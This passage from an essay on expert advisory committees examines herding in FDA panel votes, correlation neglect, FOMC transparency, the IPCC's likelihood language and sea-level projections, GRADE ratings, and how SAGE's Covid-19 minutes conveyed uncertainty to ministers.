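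Members also have social reasons to discuss what everyone already knows. Repeating a well-known fact gets nods of agreement, but a member who raises a new one has to explain it and may look foolish. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel with members from different fields, who may concentrate on an applicant's track record because all of them can judge it.

The experiments overstate how often this leads to a wrong answer, because the researchers chose the facts so that the shared ones would mislead. On a real committee, the facts everybody knows are usually a fair guide. But a sponsor who appoints a mix of specialists wants the facts that only one of them knows, and it is unclear whether a mixed group shares these facts more readily. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups whose members differed more shared less information. *Design and evaluation of a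 clinical competency committee*, a paper on panels that assess trainee doctors, cites research that found the opposite. In FDA transcripts, discussions ranged more widely when a committee included more professions and when its members had sat together more often. If familiarity makes people more willing to speak up, standing bodies have another advantage.

### Growing surer without learning anything

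Suppose two members of a drug committee have read the same clinical trial, and its result is four times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. Each began by thinking the drug was equally likely to work or not, so each is now 80% sure that it works. If they meet, find that they agree, and treat each other's opinion as separate evidence, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and both become 94% sure. But both opinions rest on the same trial, so members who keep doing this will be 94% sure of conclusions that are right only 80% of the time.

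Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It is easy to make in a long meeting because members repeat the shared facts most, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition. According to Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, discussion often strengthens the preferences members brought with them. In the 1990s the psychologists Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez asked people to make predictions, for instance about American football games, before and after discussing them with someone else. The conversations made people more confident but hardly more accurate.

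Discussion can also move a group's position. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found that groups tend to choose somewhat riskier options than individuals do. The studies' results conflict, though, and it is hard to say what counts as the risky option when a committee is only stating a probability.

Members can still learn from discussion. In the IDEA studies, experts who had first written down their own estimates became more accurate after discussing them. But confidence can rise whether or not accuracy does, so a committee cannot conclude that it has learned something just because it feels surer. If a secretariat tests its members with questions whose answers are known, it could repeat some of those questions after a discussion and check whether the members' ranges narrowed more than their accuracy justified.

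### Whether the most confident members are right

A committee might do well if its surest members were usually right, since they are likely to press their views hardest. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2022), in *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested this with 2,153 people and 15 puzzles that people often get wrong. In one version, participants answered each puzzle alone, then joined a committee of ten and chose how strongly to vote for their own answers. Other participants only reported how sure they were of their answers.

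On average, people with the right answer voted more strongly, so the committees' answers were better than their members' answers. But the benefit depended heavily on the puzzle. In a puzzle about whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, the correlation between confidence and being right was 0.39. In one about regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, it was −0.13, so more confident people were slightly more likely to be wrong. Weighting by confidence hardly helped with correlation neglect, the mistake of treating related evidence as independent, so members who have counted the same trial twice are unlikely to sound less sure than the others.

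Enke and colleagues found tentative signs that confidence is least reliable when a wrong answer feels obvious. They also asked other researchers to predict the results, and these researchers consistently overestimated how closely confidence would track accuracy. A chair probably makes the same mistake when she lets the most confident member settle a question. The participants in the experiment never met, so they could not be swayed by tone of voice or reputation, which can influence members of a real committee.

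### Why voting in turn goes wrong

Members who vote one after another can influence each other even without arguing. Suppose a committee has to say whether a drug is safe, and the drug is initially as likely to be safe as not. Each member has a private view that is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They vote aloud in turn, and each wants her own vote to be right.

When members vote aloud in turn, the first votes for her private view. If the second member agrees with her, he votes the same way. If he disagrees, the two views cancel out, and we assume he votes for his own. The third member can therefore work out what both of them thought. If they agreed, she should follow them even if her own view is different, because two views outweigh one. The others then can't infer her view from her vote, so the fourth member is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone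 after him. Economists call this an information cascade, and voting with earlier speakers against one's own assessment is known as herding.

The first two members are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they split, the third and fourth members start again as though they were the first two. When a run of identical votes eventually begins, the probability that it is wrong is therefore

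0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

or a little over 15%. Adding more members hardly changes this, because they only join the run.

If 13 such members vote at the same moment, the majority is wrong only when at least seven of them are. The probability of this is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 13, of

C(13, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹³⁻ᵏ

where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of 13. It comes to about 6%. The members know exactly as much as before, but the committee makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

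Voting one after another harms calibration even more. All 13 members agree whenever the first two do, which happens 58% of the time, and the unanimous verdict is right in 84% of those cases. A reader who assumed the 13 votes were independent, each with a 70% chance of being right, would put the odds in the verdict's favour at (0.7/0.3)¹³, or about 60,000 to 1, when they are actually about 5 to 1.

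The example assumes that members are equally accurate, know this, reason correctly, and see one another's votes but not the reasons for them. On a real committee, a member with unusually strong evidence can break a run of identical votes, and members who have talked all day already know much of what their colleagues think. Shared errors would raise both the 15% and the 6%.

### The FDA's change of voting rule

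Members of the FDA's drug committees used to vote in turn, starting with whomever the chair chose, and each explained their vote as they announced it. When a committee considered the painkiller rofecoxib, later sold as Vioxx, in 1999, the member the chair called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously, at first often by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member reads out her vote and explains it only after the count. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, connect the reform to the controversy over the 2005 vote on Vioxx and other COX-2 inhibitors. Critics suspected that conformity among members favoured the drug companies. The FDA cited research on "momentum" in sequential voting. It also worried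 that early voters' comments could change how later members understood the question, so that members answered different questions.

Unanimous votes became much rarer after members switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) examined 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014 and found that the share of questions ending in a unanimous vote fell from 48% to 29%. The drop alone does not prove that members had been herding, since the questions might have become harder. Newham and Midjord therefore built a model in which some members rely only on their own view and others also consider earlier votes. To distinguish these two types of members, they used the exact order of votes, which followed the seating plan and had no clear relation to members' education or experience.

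By one estimate, when members of FDA advisory committees voted in turn, about half were willing to herd, meaning they would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of votes were herd votes, because a member's own view usually agreed with the earlier votes or was strong enough to outweigh them. On a committee of eleven, that is about one vote per question, which is often enough to make a split vote unanimous. In simulations of a question that was evenly balanced at the outset, herding raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Unanimity also carries weight with the FDA, which follows about 97% of unanimous recommendations, compared with 82% of those backed only by a majority.

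Of the temporary members, 55% were willing to herd, compared with 38% of regular members. This is unfortunate because the FDA often adds temporary members for their special knowledge of a drug or disease. The model also suggests that voting in turn does the most harm when members' information is poor, as it tends to be when a government asks about a new danger.

### How the new rule changed the discussion

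Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. A member who knows she will hear other people's votes and reasons before she votes has little need to speak during the discussion. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out before the vote what her colleagues know, so she has a reason to ask them.

Chan and Markou tested this on the transcripts of 563 FDA meetings about drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016. They used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words in each discussion were spread. By this measure, discussions were broader after the change. Members also addressed more of their questions to one another by name (9.9% of all questions, up from 8.0%), and speaking time was more evenly shared. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45% to 26%, or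 to 32% after adjustment for differences between the meetings. Chan and Markou attribute just over half of the adjusted fall to the broader discussions, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

Both studies conclude that simultaneous voting is better, but for different reasons. Herding of the size that Newham and Midjord estimate would account for most of the fall in unanimity, while Chan and Markou attribute much less of the fall to herding and more to wider discussions. Newham and Midjord's model doesn't include discussion, so it cannot detect this effect. But wider discussions would not explain a pattern in the order of votes, so both herding and discussion probably played a part. Chan and Markou's estimate of how much each contributed is also uncertain, because whatever made a discussion range widely, such as a drug that was hard to assess, could also have divided the vote.

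Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to the drugs after approval, which few studies of committees can do. Of the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 under the old rule later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, compared with 5 of 145 under the new rule. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious type of warning, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%. Committees recommended 67% of drugs under the old rule and 72% under the new one, so they had not simply become stricter.

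This is encouraging but not conclusive. With only 11 withdrawals, chance alone would put six or more of them in the earlier group about one time in ten. The later drugs had also been on the market for less time. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not. Every committee changed its rule on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period, but the results on unanimity and discussion held up when Chan and Markou adjusted for conflicts and looked only at the three years on either side of the change.

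FDA officials have more recently considered holding fewer votes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* cites a survey of more than 400 current and former committee members, 95% of whom wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products. Simultaneous votes are worth keeping because they give the agency a record of disagreement that a summary of the discussion could understate.

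### Who speaks first

Simultaneous voting does not stop early speakers from shaping the discussion. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied meetings between 1997 and 2005 at which an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices was divided. The seating plan determined the speaking order, and members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This was true whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously, although the evidence for simultaneous votes was weaker.

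In the worked example, the dissenters are among the first few voters, because everyone later joins the run. Broniatowski and Magee found the reverse, possibly because early speakers set the terms of the debate and win over the undecided, while those at the end of the table speak after most people have made up their minds. Their study does not contradict Newham and Midjord, because it leaves out unanimous meetings, where the strongest herding would appear. It also covers only one panel, and the seats were not assigned at random. Still, a chair can easily change the speaking order from one question to the next.

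### Deliberating in public

Members of FDA advisory committees vote simultaneously but in public, and Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot. The usual argument for open voting is that people behave better when others can see them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham generally agreed, but favoured secrecy when openness would give particular interests power over voters. An adviser whose minister can dismiss her is in a similar position.

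Openness can also discourage members from admitting that they disagree. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank showed why in a 2007 model, which Renes and Visser (2024) describe and test in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*. In the model, a committee of two has to approve or reject a risky project. An able member sees the truth, while any other member's view is no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is able, including the members. Two able members always agree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is not able. If half of all experts are able, an outsider should put each member's chance of being able at 60% after learning that the two agreed, but at 33% after learning that they disagreed.

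Members who care about their reputations want to look united. In a model of a two-member committee, outsiders cannot tell from the members' public statements whether they agreed in private. The members also sometimes approve a risky project when their disagreement should have stopped it, because outsiders expect a committee to approve such a project only if both members favour it.

Renes and Visser tested the model in a laboratory. Half of the participants formed two-person committees, and the rest judged the members' ability. In some versions, members earned more if the judges thought well of them. As predicted, the judges gave higher marks to committees that approved the risky project. But members with a reputation to protect did not approve bad projects any more often than those without one. About half of them also made statements that at least partly reflected what they had seen, although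 the model predicted that they would hide it. Judges learned considerably more about the members from decisions and statements together than from decisions alone. People seem to be more honest than the model assumes, at least when only a small payment is at stake. A scientist with a career to protect may be more guarded.

Another laboratory study, by Fehrler and Hughes, fits the theory better. Renes and Visser report that making the discussion public in that experiment stifled the exchange of information and left members unwilling to change their minds.

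The best evidence from real experts concerns the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It decides policy instead of advising on it, but its members argue over evidence much as advisers do. Until 1993, most members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. That autumn they learned that transcripts going back to the 1970s had survived, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew their words would be published.

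In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to track the topics that members discussed. They compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that people with less established reputations care more about how they look. With greater transparency, newer members came better prepared, with more figures and a wider range of topics, but took less part in the back-and-forth over policy. Their remarks also had more influence on what their colleagues went on to discuss, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation seems to outweigh the loss of debate. More influence does not necessarily mean more accuracy, however, and the study does not establish that interest-rate decisions improved.

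A sponsor can get members to prepare without publishing their conversations, for example by asking for written estimates with reasons. Restoring members' willingness to disagree once they have become wary is harder. An advisory body that is free to choose would probably do best to talk in private and then publish its votes and the reasons for them. Most US federal committees do not have that choice because they normally have to meet in public.

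### What a chair can do

The easiest improvement is for the chair to speak last. In the worked example, if she votes first and the other members give her view twice as much weight as their own, they will all follow her, even if they disagree. If she is no better informed than the others, a committee of 13 then has a 30% chance of being wrong, nearly five times as high as when they vote simultaneously. As chair of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan usually opened the debate on interest rates with his own recommendation. A chair who also works for the sponsor, as SAGE's did, has another reason to wait, because members may take her opinion for the government's.

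If the chair polls members privately before and after the discussion, revealing a large majority in the first poll may discourage the one member who knows something the others don't from speaking up. It may therefore be safer to describe only how widely the answers are spread, without saying which side is ahead, until the members have gone through the evidence. The second poll should be anonymous, so that it shows whether members who stopped objecting have changed their minds.

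Between the polls, the chair should ask members for their reasons before their positions. If each member began with the evidence she knew best and its source, the three judges in the hidden-profile example would soon hear all of A's strengths. The two members who had read the same trial would also find out that they were relying on the same evidence. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when their discussions were structured. In the studies they combined, structure could mean telling members to share what they knew, warning them to review all the information before deciding, or using a format that ensured everyone took part. A chair can do all of these, and she can also address questions by name to the specialists who have said least.

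How the chair describes the task may also affect whether a committee reaches the right answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they had to make a judgement without enough. When only some members knew important clues, the groups that thought they could solve the case did so more often. Few advisory questions have an answer that a committee can prove, and a chair should not pretend otherwise. But she can break a vague question such as "is this drug safe enough?" into parts that do have answers, such as how many patients in the trials had heart attacks.

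Committee members should all vote at the same time and explain their votes afterwards. FDA committees often vote on several questions in one meeting, so members know how their colleagues voted on one question before they vote on the next. The chair can avoid this by collecting the votes on every question before announcing any results.

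## From private judgements to published wording

After the members of an advisory body reach their judgements, someone has to write them down for people who were not in the room. The wording can make the group look more or less sure than it was. The IPCC takes years over this and follows written rules at every stage, whereas SAGE in early 2020 often had only a day or two.

### How a finding passes through the IPCC

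In 2013 the IPCC reported that if greenhouse gas emissions stayed high, the sea would "likely" rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. It had "medium confidence" in this range. Both terms have official meanings, and several people worked on the range before it was published.

Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees. According to Bommasani (2025) in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the bureau looks for expertise in the topic and a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The authors argue over findings until they agree, rather than voting. If they cannot agree, they use standard terms to express the remaining uncertainty.

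Michael Mastrandrea, Christopher Field and colleagues set out those terms in a 2010 guidance note for authors. Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they grade the agreement as low, medium or high. They use the two grades to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, but no formula connects the grades to the level. A confidence level describes how strongly scientific knowledge supports a finding and is not a probability.

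This grading can remove a whole line of evidence from the headline figure. In 2013 the sea-level authors had projections from models of physical processes and from statistical models that extended the past relationship between temperature and sea level. Some of the statistical models projected about twice as much rise. Scientists did not agree that the statistical models were reliable, so the authors gave them low confidence and based the published range on the physical models, though the chapter still reported the higher figures.

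If the evidence is good enough to support a probability, the authors can add a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The sea-level assessment added uncertainty at this step. Its models produced a range that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time if the models were right. Because the models might share faults, the assessment called the range only "likely", meaning it had at least a 66% chance of containing the true figure. If errors are normally distributed and the true chance was 66%, the real uncertainty was about 1.7 times as wide as the models implied. This was a sensible allowance for shared errors, which most committees ignore.

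It also made the range easier to misread. A "likely" range can leave up to a 34% chance that the true value lies outside it. If that chance is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of a rise of more than 0.98 metres could be as high as 17%, which matters to anyone building a sea wall. Some readers took 0.98 metres as the ceiling, and the chapter's lead authors wrote to the journal *Science* to point out that the rise had roughly a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range.

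The guidance note also warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion. This is good advice, but the IPCC does not require it, and a team that ignores it can use the same terms as one that follows it.

### Review and government approval

Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The 2013 volume on physical science drew 54,677 comments. Authors have to answer each one in writing, and review editors, usually two to four for each chapter, check that they do. Reviewers can point out missing studies and make authors withdraw claims that go beyond the evidence.

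Expert review can also fail to correct an overconfident claim. In 2007 the IPCC reported a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the current rate. The date came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in. After the error became public in 2010, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council concluded that the review editors had not made sure the authors dealt with the comments, and recommended giving review editors more authority.

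The council also criticised how some authors had used the confidence scale. In the 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but the council found it attached to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to disprove. It recommended that authors state probabilities only when the outcome was well defined and the evidence sufficient. The 2010 guidance dropped the numbers from the confidence scale, and the IPCC kept both scales for its sixth report, published between 2021 and 2023. Authors can no longer give odds on untestable claims, but their confidence levels can't be checked against outcomes either, because "medium confidence" does not predict how often a finding will prove true.

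In the last stage, governments accept the long chapters as a whole but approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and they all have to agree. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Approving each line gives every government a reason to stand by the result, and delegates sometimes make an obscure sentence clearer. But the need for unanimity also lets one determined government hold up any sentence until the others give way.

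In practice, governments mostly remove material from the summary. At the 2007 meeting on the effects of climate change, delegates from China and Saudi Arabia objected to "very high confidence" in a sentence about damage already visible in natural systems. The approved sentence gave no level of confidence. In 2014 Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. The chapters kept the full account, but few ministers read them. Omissions are therefore a greater concern for readers of the summary than false statements.

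### The sea-level range of 2007

The best-known omission is in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection, which left out the possibility that ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica would speed up. The projected range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres included ice flow only at the speed observed between 1993 and 2003. The authors decided this themselves, before governments saw the text, because they could not agree on how much faster the ice might move and judged that the published research gave them no basis for a figure.

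The summary explained that if the flow increased in step with warming, the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. It added that a larger rise could not be ruled out and that no upper bound could be given. A careful reader would have concluded that the sea might rise by 0.79 metres, or by some larger amount of unknown probability. But the table gave 0.59 metres, and readers repeat a number in a table more often than the note beneath it.

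The IPCC's 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres. Because the top of the 2007 range was lower, some newspapers reported that scientists had become less worried. But the two ranges covered slightly different periods and treated uncertainty differently, and the 2007 report noted that they would have been similar if both had been calculated the same way. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to play down the possibilities it understood least, which were the ones policymakers most needed to hear about.

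The Netherlands has a lot to lose from flooding, so in 2008 a Dutch government committee on flood protection asked its own experts for a high-end estimate instead of relying on the table. It planned for a sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.30 metres by 2100, including the sinking of the land. A country with less expertise or money would probably have used the table.

Later reports included faster ice flow in their ranges. The 2013 range reached 0.98 metres, and in 2019 an IPCC special report raised the top of the likely range to 1.10 metres for high emissions. In 2021 the IPCC returned to a likely range similar to that of 2013, 0.63 to 1.01 metres, but added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. It gave low confidence to this figure, which was based partly on a study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had used Cooke's model to question ice-sheet experts.

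The 2007 report could have included something similar. A low-confidence figure may turn out to be badly wrong, and opponents will quote it out of context, but people planning sea defences still need one, as the Dutch committee did.

### Checking the IPCC's record

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007, including several from IPCC reports, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. The number rose to 14 when the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

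In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues examined the sea-level projection in the IPCC's second report, from the mid-1990s. Its middle estimate was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, so an overestimate elsewhere must have offset part of this error. The nearly correct total was therefore a weaker reason to trust the next projection than it seemed.

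These studies test projections, and the IPCC's likelihood terms are harder to test. Testing "likely" would mean collecting many findings given that label, waiting until the answers were known, and counting how many were right. Even then, any result from 66% to 100% would pass. A team that said "likely" only about things it could have called virtually certain would pass despite being badly underconfident. If climate scientists do err on the side of least drama, as Brysse and colleagues suspect, that error would be hard to detect with this scale.

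### What readers hear when scientists say "likely"

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Many gave answers outside the IPCC's official ranges, even when they had its table of definitions. They read "very likely" as less probable than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more probable. Their own opinions about climate change also affected their answers.

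Budescu and a larger team repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. People's answers were again too close to 50%. Printing the numerical range beside the term in each sentence brought their answers closer to what the IPCC meant, and this pattern was very stable across countries.

These misreadings can add to the authors' caution. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a figure will fall within a range, and the authors call the range "likely" to allow for faults in the model. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% now thinks the chance of a figure outside the range is 40%, four times what the model implied. Only part of that increase reflects the authors' doubts about the model. The rest is accidental, and an advisory body can avoid most of it by writing "likely (66–100%)".

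Using the same words as another body does not help if the definitions differ. British intelligence analysts use a scale where "likely" means about 55 to 75%, so they would call an event with a 60% chance "likely" and the IPCC would not. On the analysts' scale, a "remote chance" is at most about 5%. If Southwood's working party had used it in 1989, ministers would at least have known what its members meant by "remote", and could have asked whether 5% was low enough for a fatal disease.

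### GRADE and the test of its ratings

Panels that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. They use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients normally starts at low. A panel then lowers the rating if the studies are biased, contradict one another, include too few patients or measure something other than what the panel wants to know, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating for observational evidence, for instance when a treatment has a very large effect.

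GRADE makes a panel give reasons that outsiders can challenge. In 2015, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether its ratings predict which estimates later evidence will support, using the version of GRADE that US government-funded review centres use. They chose medical questions for which the evidence had eventually earned a high rating. From these they prepared 160 documents presenting evidence of different quality, and asked professional reviewers to rate it. They then checked whether the estimate in each document agreed with the eventual one.

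The ratings did little better than chance at predicting which findings would last. In pairs where one finding lasted and the other did not, the lasting one had the higher rating 56 to 58% of the time, counting ties as half, when guessing would give 50%. Findings with a high rating held up less often than people who produce and use such reviews expected, and findings with a low rating held up more often than they expected.

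This probably understates what GRADE can do, because all the questions had ended up with strong evidence, and weak early findings on them may have been more reliable than weak findings in general. But a panel that applies clear criteria carefully can still produce poorly calibrated ratings, and only a comparison with later results would reveal this.

### How SAGE wrote its advice

SAGE expressed its advice as a single view, which its secretariat wrote up as minutes after each meeting. The two chairs, Vallance and Whitty, approved the minutes, and the secretariat circulated them within government. The practice of giving a single view went back to Dame Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

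The modelling sub-group could agree on a single view without compromising between its teams' estimates. GO-Science, the government office that provided the secretariat, described the process in its closing submissions to the Covid-19 inquiry. When one team's estimate of the virus's spread differed from the rest, the sub-group asked why. Sometimes the team had used different data or assumptions. If its result still looked sound after this check, the sub-group reflected it in its stated level of certainty. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the sub-group, estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by two days at most.

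Whoever drafted the minutes had a lot of influence over how sure SAGE appeared to be. Two versions exist for the meeting of 13 March 2020, ten days before the first lockdown. *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020) records that SAGE believed there were more cases than it had expected and "we are further ahead on the epidemic curve". Its summary recommends household isolation "as soon as practical". *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), which the government published that May, states that there are "probably" more cases and "we may be further ahead", and recommends household isolation "soon". Neither document shows which came first. The differences are small, but they could have led a minister deciding whether to act that weekend to different conclusions.

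Both versions contain a much bolder claim. SAGE was "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, and it thought it a "near certainty" that countries such as China would have one after relaxing their measures. China lifted the Wuhan lockdown in April 2020 and kept infections low for nearly two years by reimposing local restrictions, but had an enormous wave after it abandoned that policy in December 2022. Whether SAGE was right depends on what it meant by relaxing and what period its prediction covered, and the minutes specify neither. EFSA's rule that a panel must define its question precisely would have exposed this ambiguity before SAGE called a second peak nearly certain.

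### What uncertainty the minutes recorded

In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, the sociologist Robert Evans (2021) read the published minutes of SAGE's first 18 meetings alongside the government's press conferences. He found that SAGE and its modellers had recorded a good deal of uncertainty. In early February the modellers warned that accurate estimates would arrive weeks after widespread outbreaks began. On 25 February SAGE noted that confidence in the modelling was low, but that more work was unlikely to change the conclusions soon, so policy would have to rest on what was available. Two days later it described a reasonable worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died. SAGE did not calculate the number of deaths this implied, which Evans put at about 480,000.

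Some disagreement also remained in the supporting papers. In mid-February some modellers thought sustained transmission in the UK in the coming weeks was a "realistic possibility", a phrase that means roughly 40 to 50% on the intelligence analysts' scale. Others thought it was more likely and might already have begun. SAGE's minutes of 20 February focused instead on improving surveillance before considering measures to slow the virus.

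SAGE was less careful about timing. On 5 March, according to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020), it supported isolating people with symptoms and their households "within 1 to 2 weeks", and shielding older and vulnerable people "roughly 2 weeks later". Yet a paper for its next meeting, on 10 March, warned that nobody could time the start of such measures optimally. Vallance later admitted to the inquiry that SAGE had been "trying to be too precise" about timing.

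Estimates of the epidemic's speed show how much a narrow range can leave out. On 16 March SAGE changed its advice and called for further social distancing as soon as possible. *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) put the number of new infections at 5,000 to 10,000 a day, with "great uncertainty", and added that cases "may be doubling" every 5 to 6 days. At that rate, cases would multiply by five to seven in two weeks. But confirmed cases had nearly doubled in the three days since the previous meeting, and a week later SAGE estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days, which would multiply it by 11 to 25 in two weeks.

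SAGE had reason not to rely on confirmed cases, which were a poor guide because testing kept changing. But it could have given a much wider range. On 19 March, Jombart, Jit and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England*, estimated a doubling time of about 7 days with an interval from 4 to 40, which corresponds to growth of between 1.3-fold and 11-fold in two weeks. They expected between 87 and 726 new critical care patients a day by the end of March. Even from ranges this wide, a minister could have seen that it was risky to wait for the central estimate to come true.

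### What reached ministers

Ministers had other sources besides the minutes. Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to meetings with them, and both said they tried to describe the range of opinion as well as the central view. Officials from several departments also sat in on SAGE. Hallett accepted that these channels existed but noted that the briefings helped only people who were present or saw a record of them. She also doubted whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

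At least one member of SAGE contacted Downing Street directly. On 10 March the modeller Neil Ferguson emailed an adviser there a paper on the timing of interventions, and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). He evidently did not want to rely on SAGE's minutes.

Ministers could misunderstand even clear advice. Vallance wrote in his notes from the summer of 2020 that Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and struggled with doubling times. Other ministers had similar trouble, and often treated scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, as forecasts. That autumn the government publicly used draft worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown, and newspapers attacked the modellers when events turned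 out differently.

On 19 March Johnson told the public that the country could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks. Six days earlier SAGE had agreed unanimously that strict measures would lead to a second peak. Evans points out that the prime minister's optimism was hard to reconcile with this advice. The warning was the firmest statement in the minutes, so overly cautious wording does not explain its absence from the press conference.

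### Where the inquiry, SAGE's defenders and its critics differ

SAGE's defenders think its wording was adequate and the problem was a lack of good data. GO-Science argues that SAGE told ministers how sure its scientists were by using words such as "may" and "could", numerical ranges and explicit confidence levels. Vallance said they were "flying blind" for lack of data. Most witnesses who thought that measures should have come earlier, given what people knew at the time, meant days earlier, not weeks. GO-Science also warns that longer minutes would have taken more time to write and that fewer people would have read them.

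However, its example of good practice, with "high confidence" printed after each claim, comes from September 2020. Hallett found that SAGE used such ratings only occasionally. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have used them more consistently from the beginning.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who served on the modelling sub-group, told the inquiry that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus, and that giving ministers a single view was likely to steer them towards particular policies. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. That is a fair objection to giving ministers several rival opinions, but it does not apply to a single statement that most members put a risk at 20% and a few put it at 60%.

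Academic critics disagree about who was at fault. Warren Pearce argued in 2020 that SAGE had downplayed the uncertainty in a key estimate. Evans thinks SAGE recorded enough of that uncertainty, and mainly blames ministers for choosing to "follow the science" when the science could not yet be certain. He thinks both SAGE and ministers set too high a standard of proof. He relied on documents and interviewed nobody, so he cannot say how forcefully Vallance and Whitty spoke in private.

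The minutes support Evans on the main point. On 5 March SAGE saw "currently no scientific grounds" for moving away from containment. On 13 March it saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation and shielding, but recommended household isolation as soon as practically possible. SAGE first treated the lack of strong evidence as a reason to wait, then recommended action despite it. Waiting would not have provided the evidence in time either. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that on 18 March SAGE noted that reliable data on the health effects of existing measures were two to three weeks away, too late to guide the next ones.

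Hallett judged that the consensus approach was effective on balance, and directed her strongest criticism at the politicians. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports her conclusion that a mandatory lockdown had already become unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one. For future emergencies, she wants SAGE's minutes to state the group's level of confidence, explain what causes the uncertainty and include a range of options for ministers.

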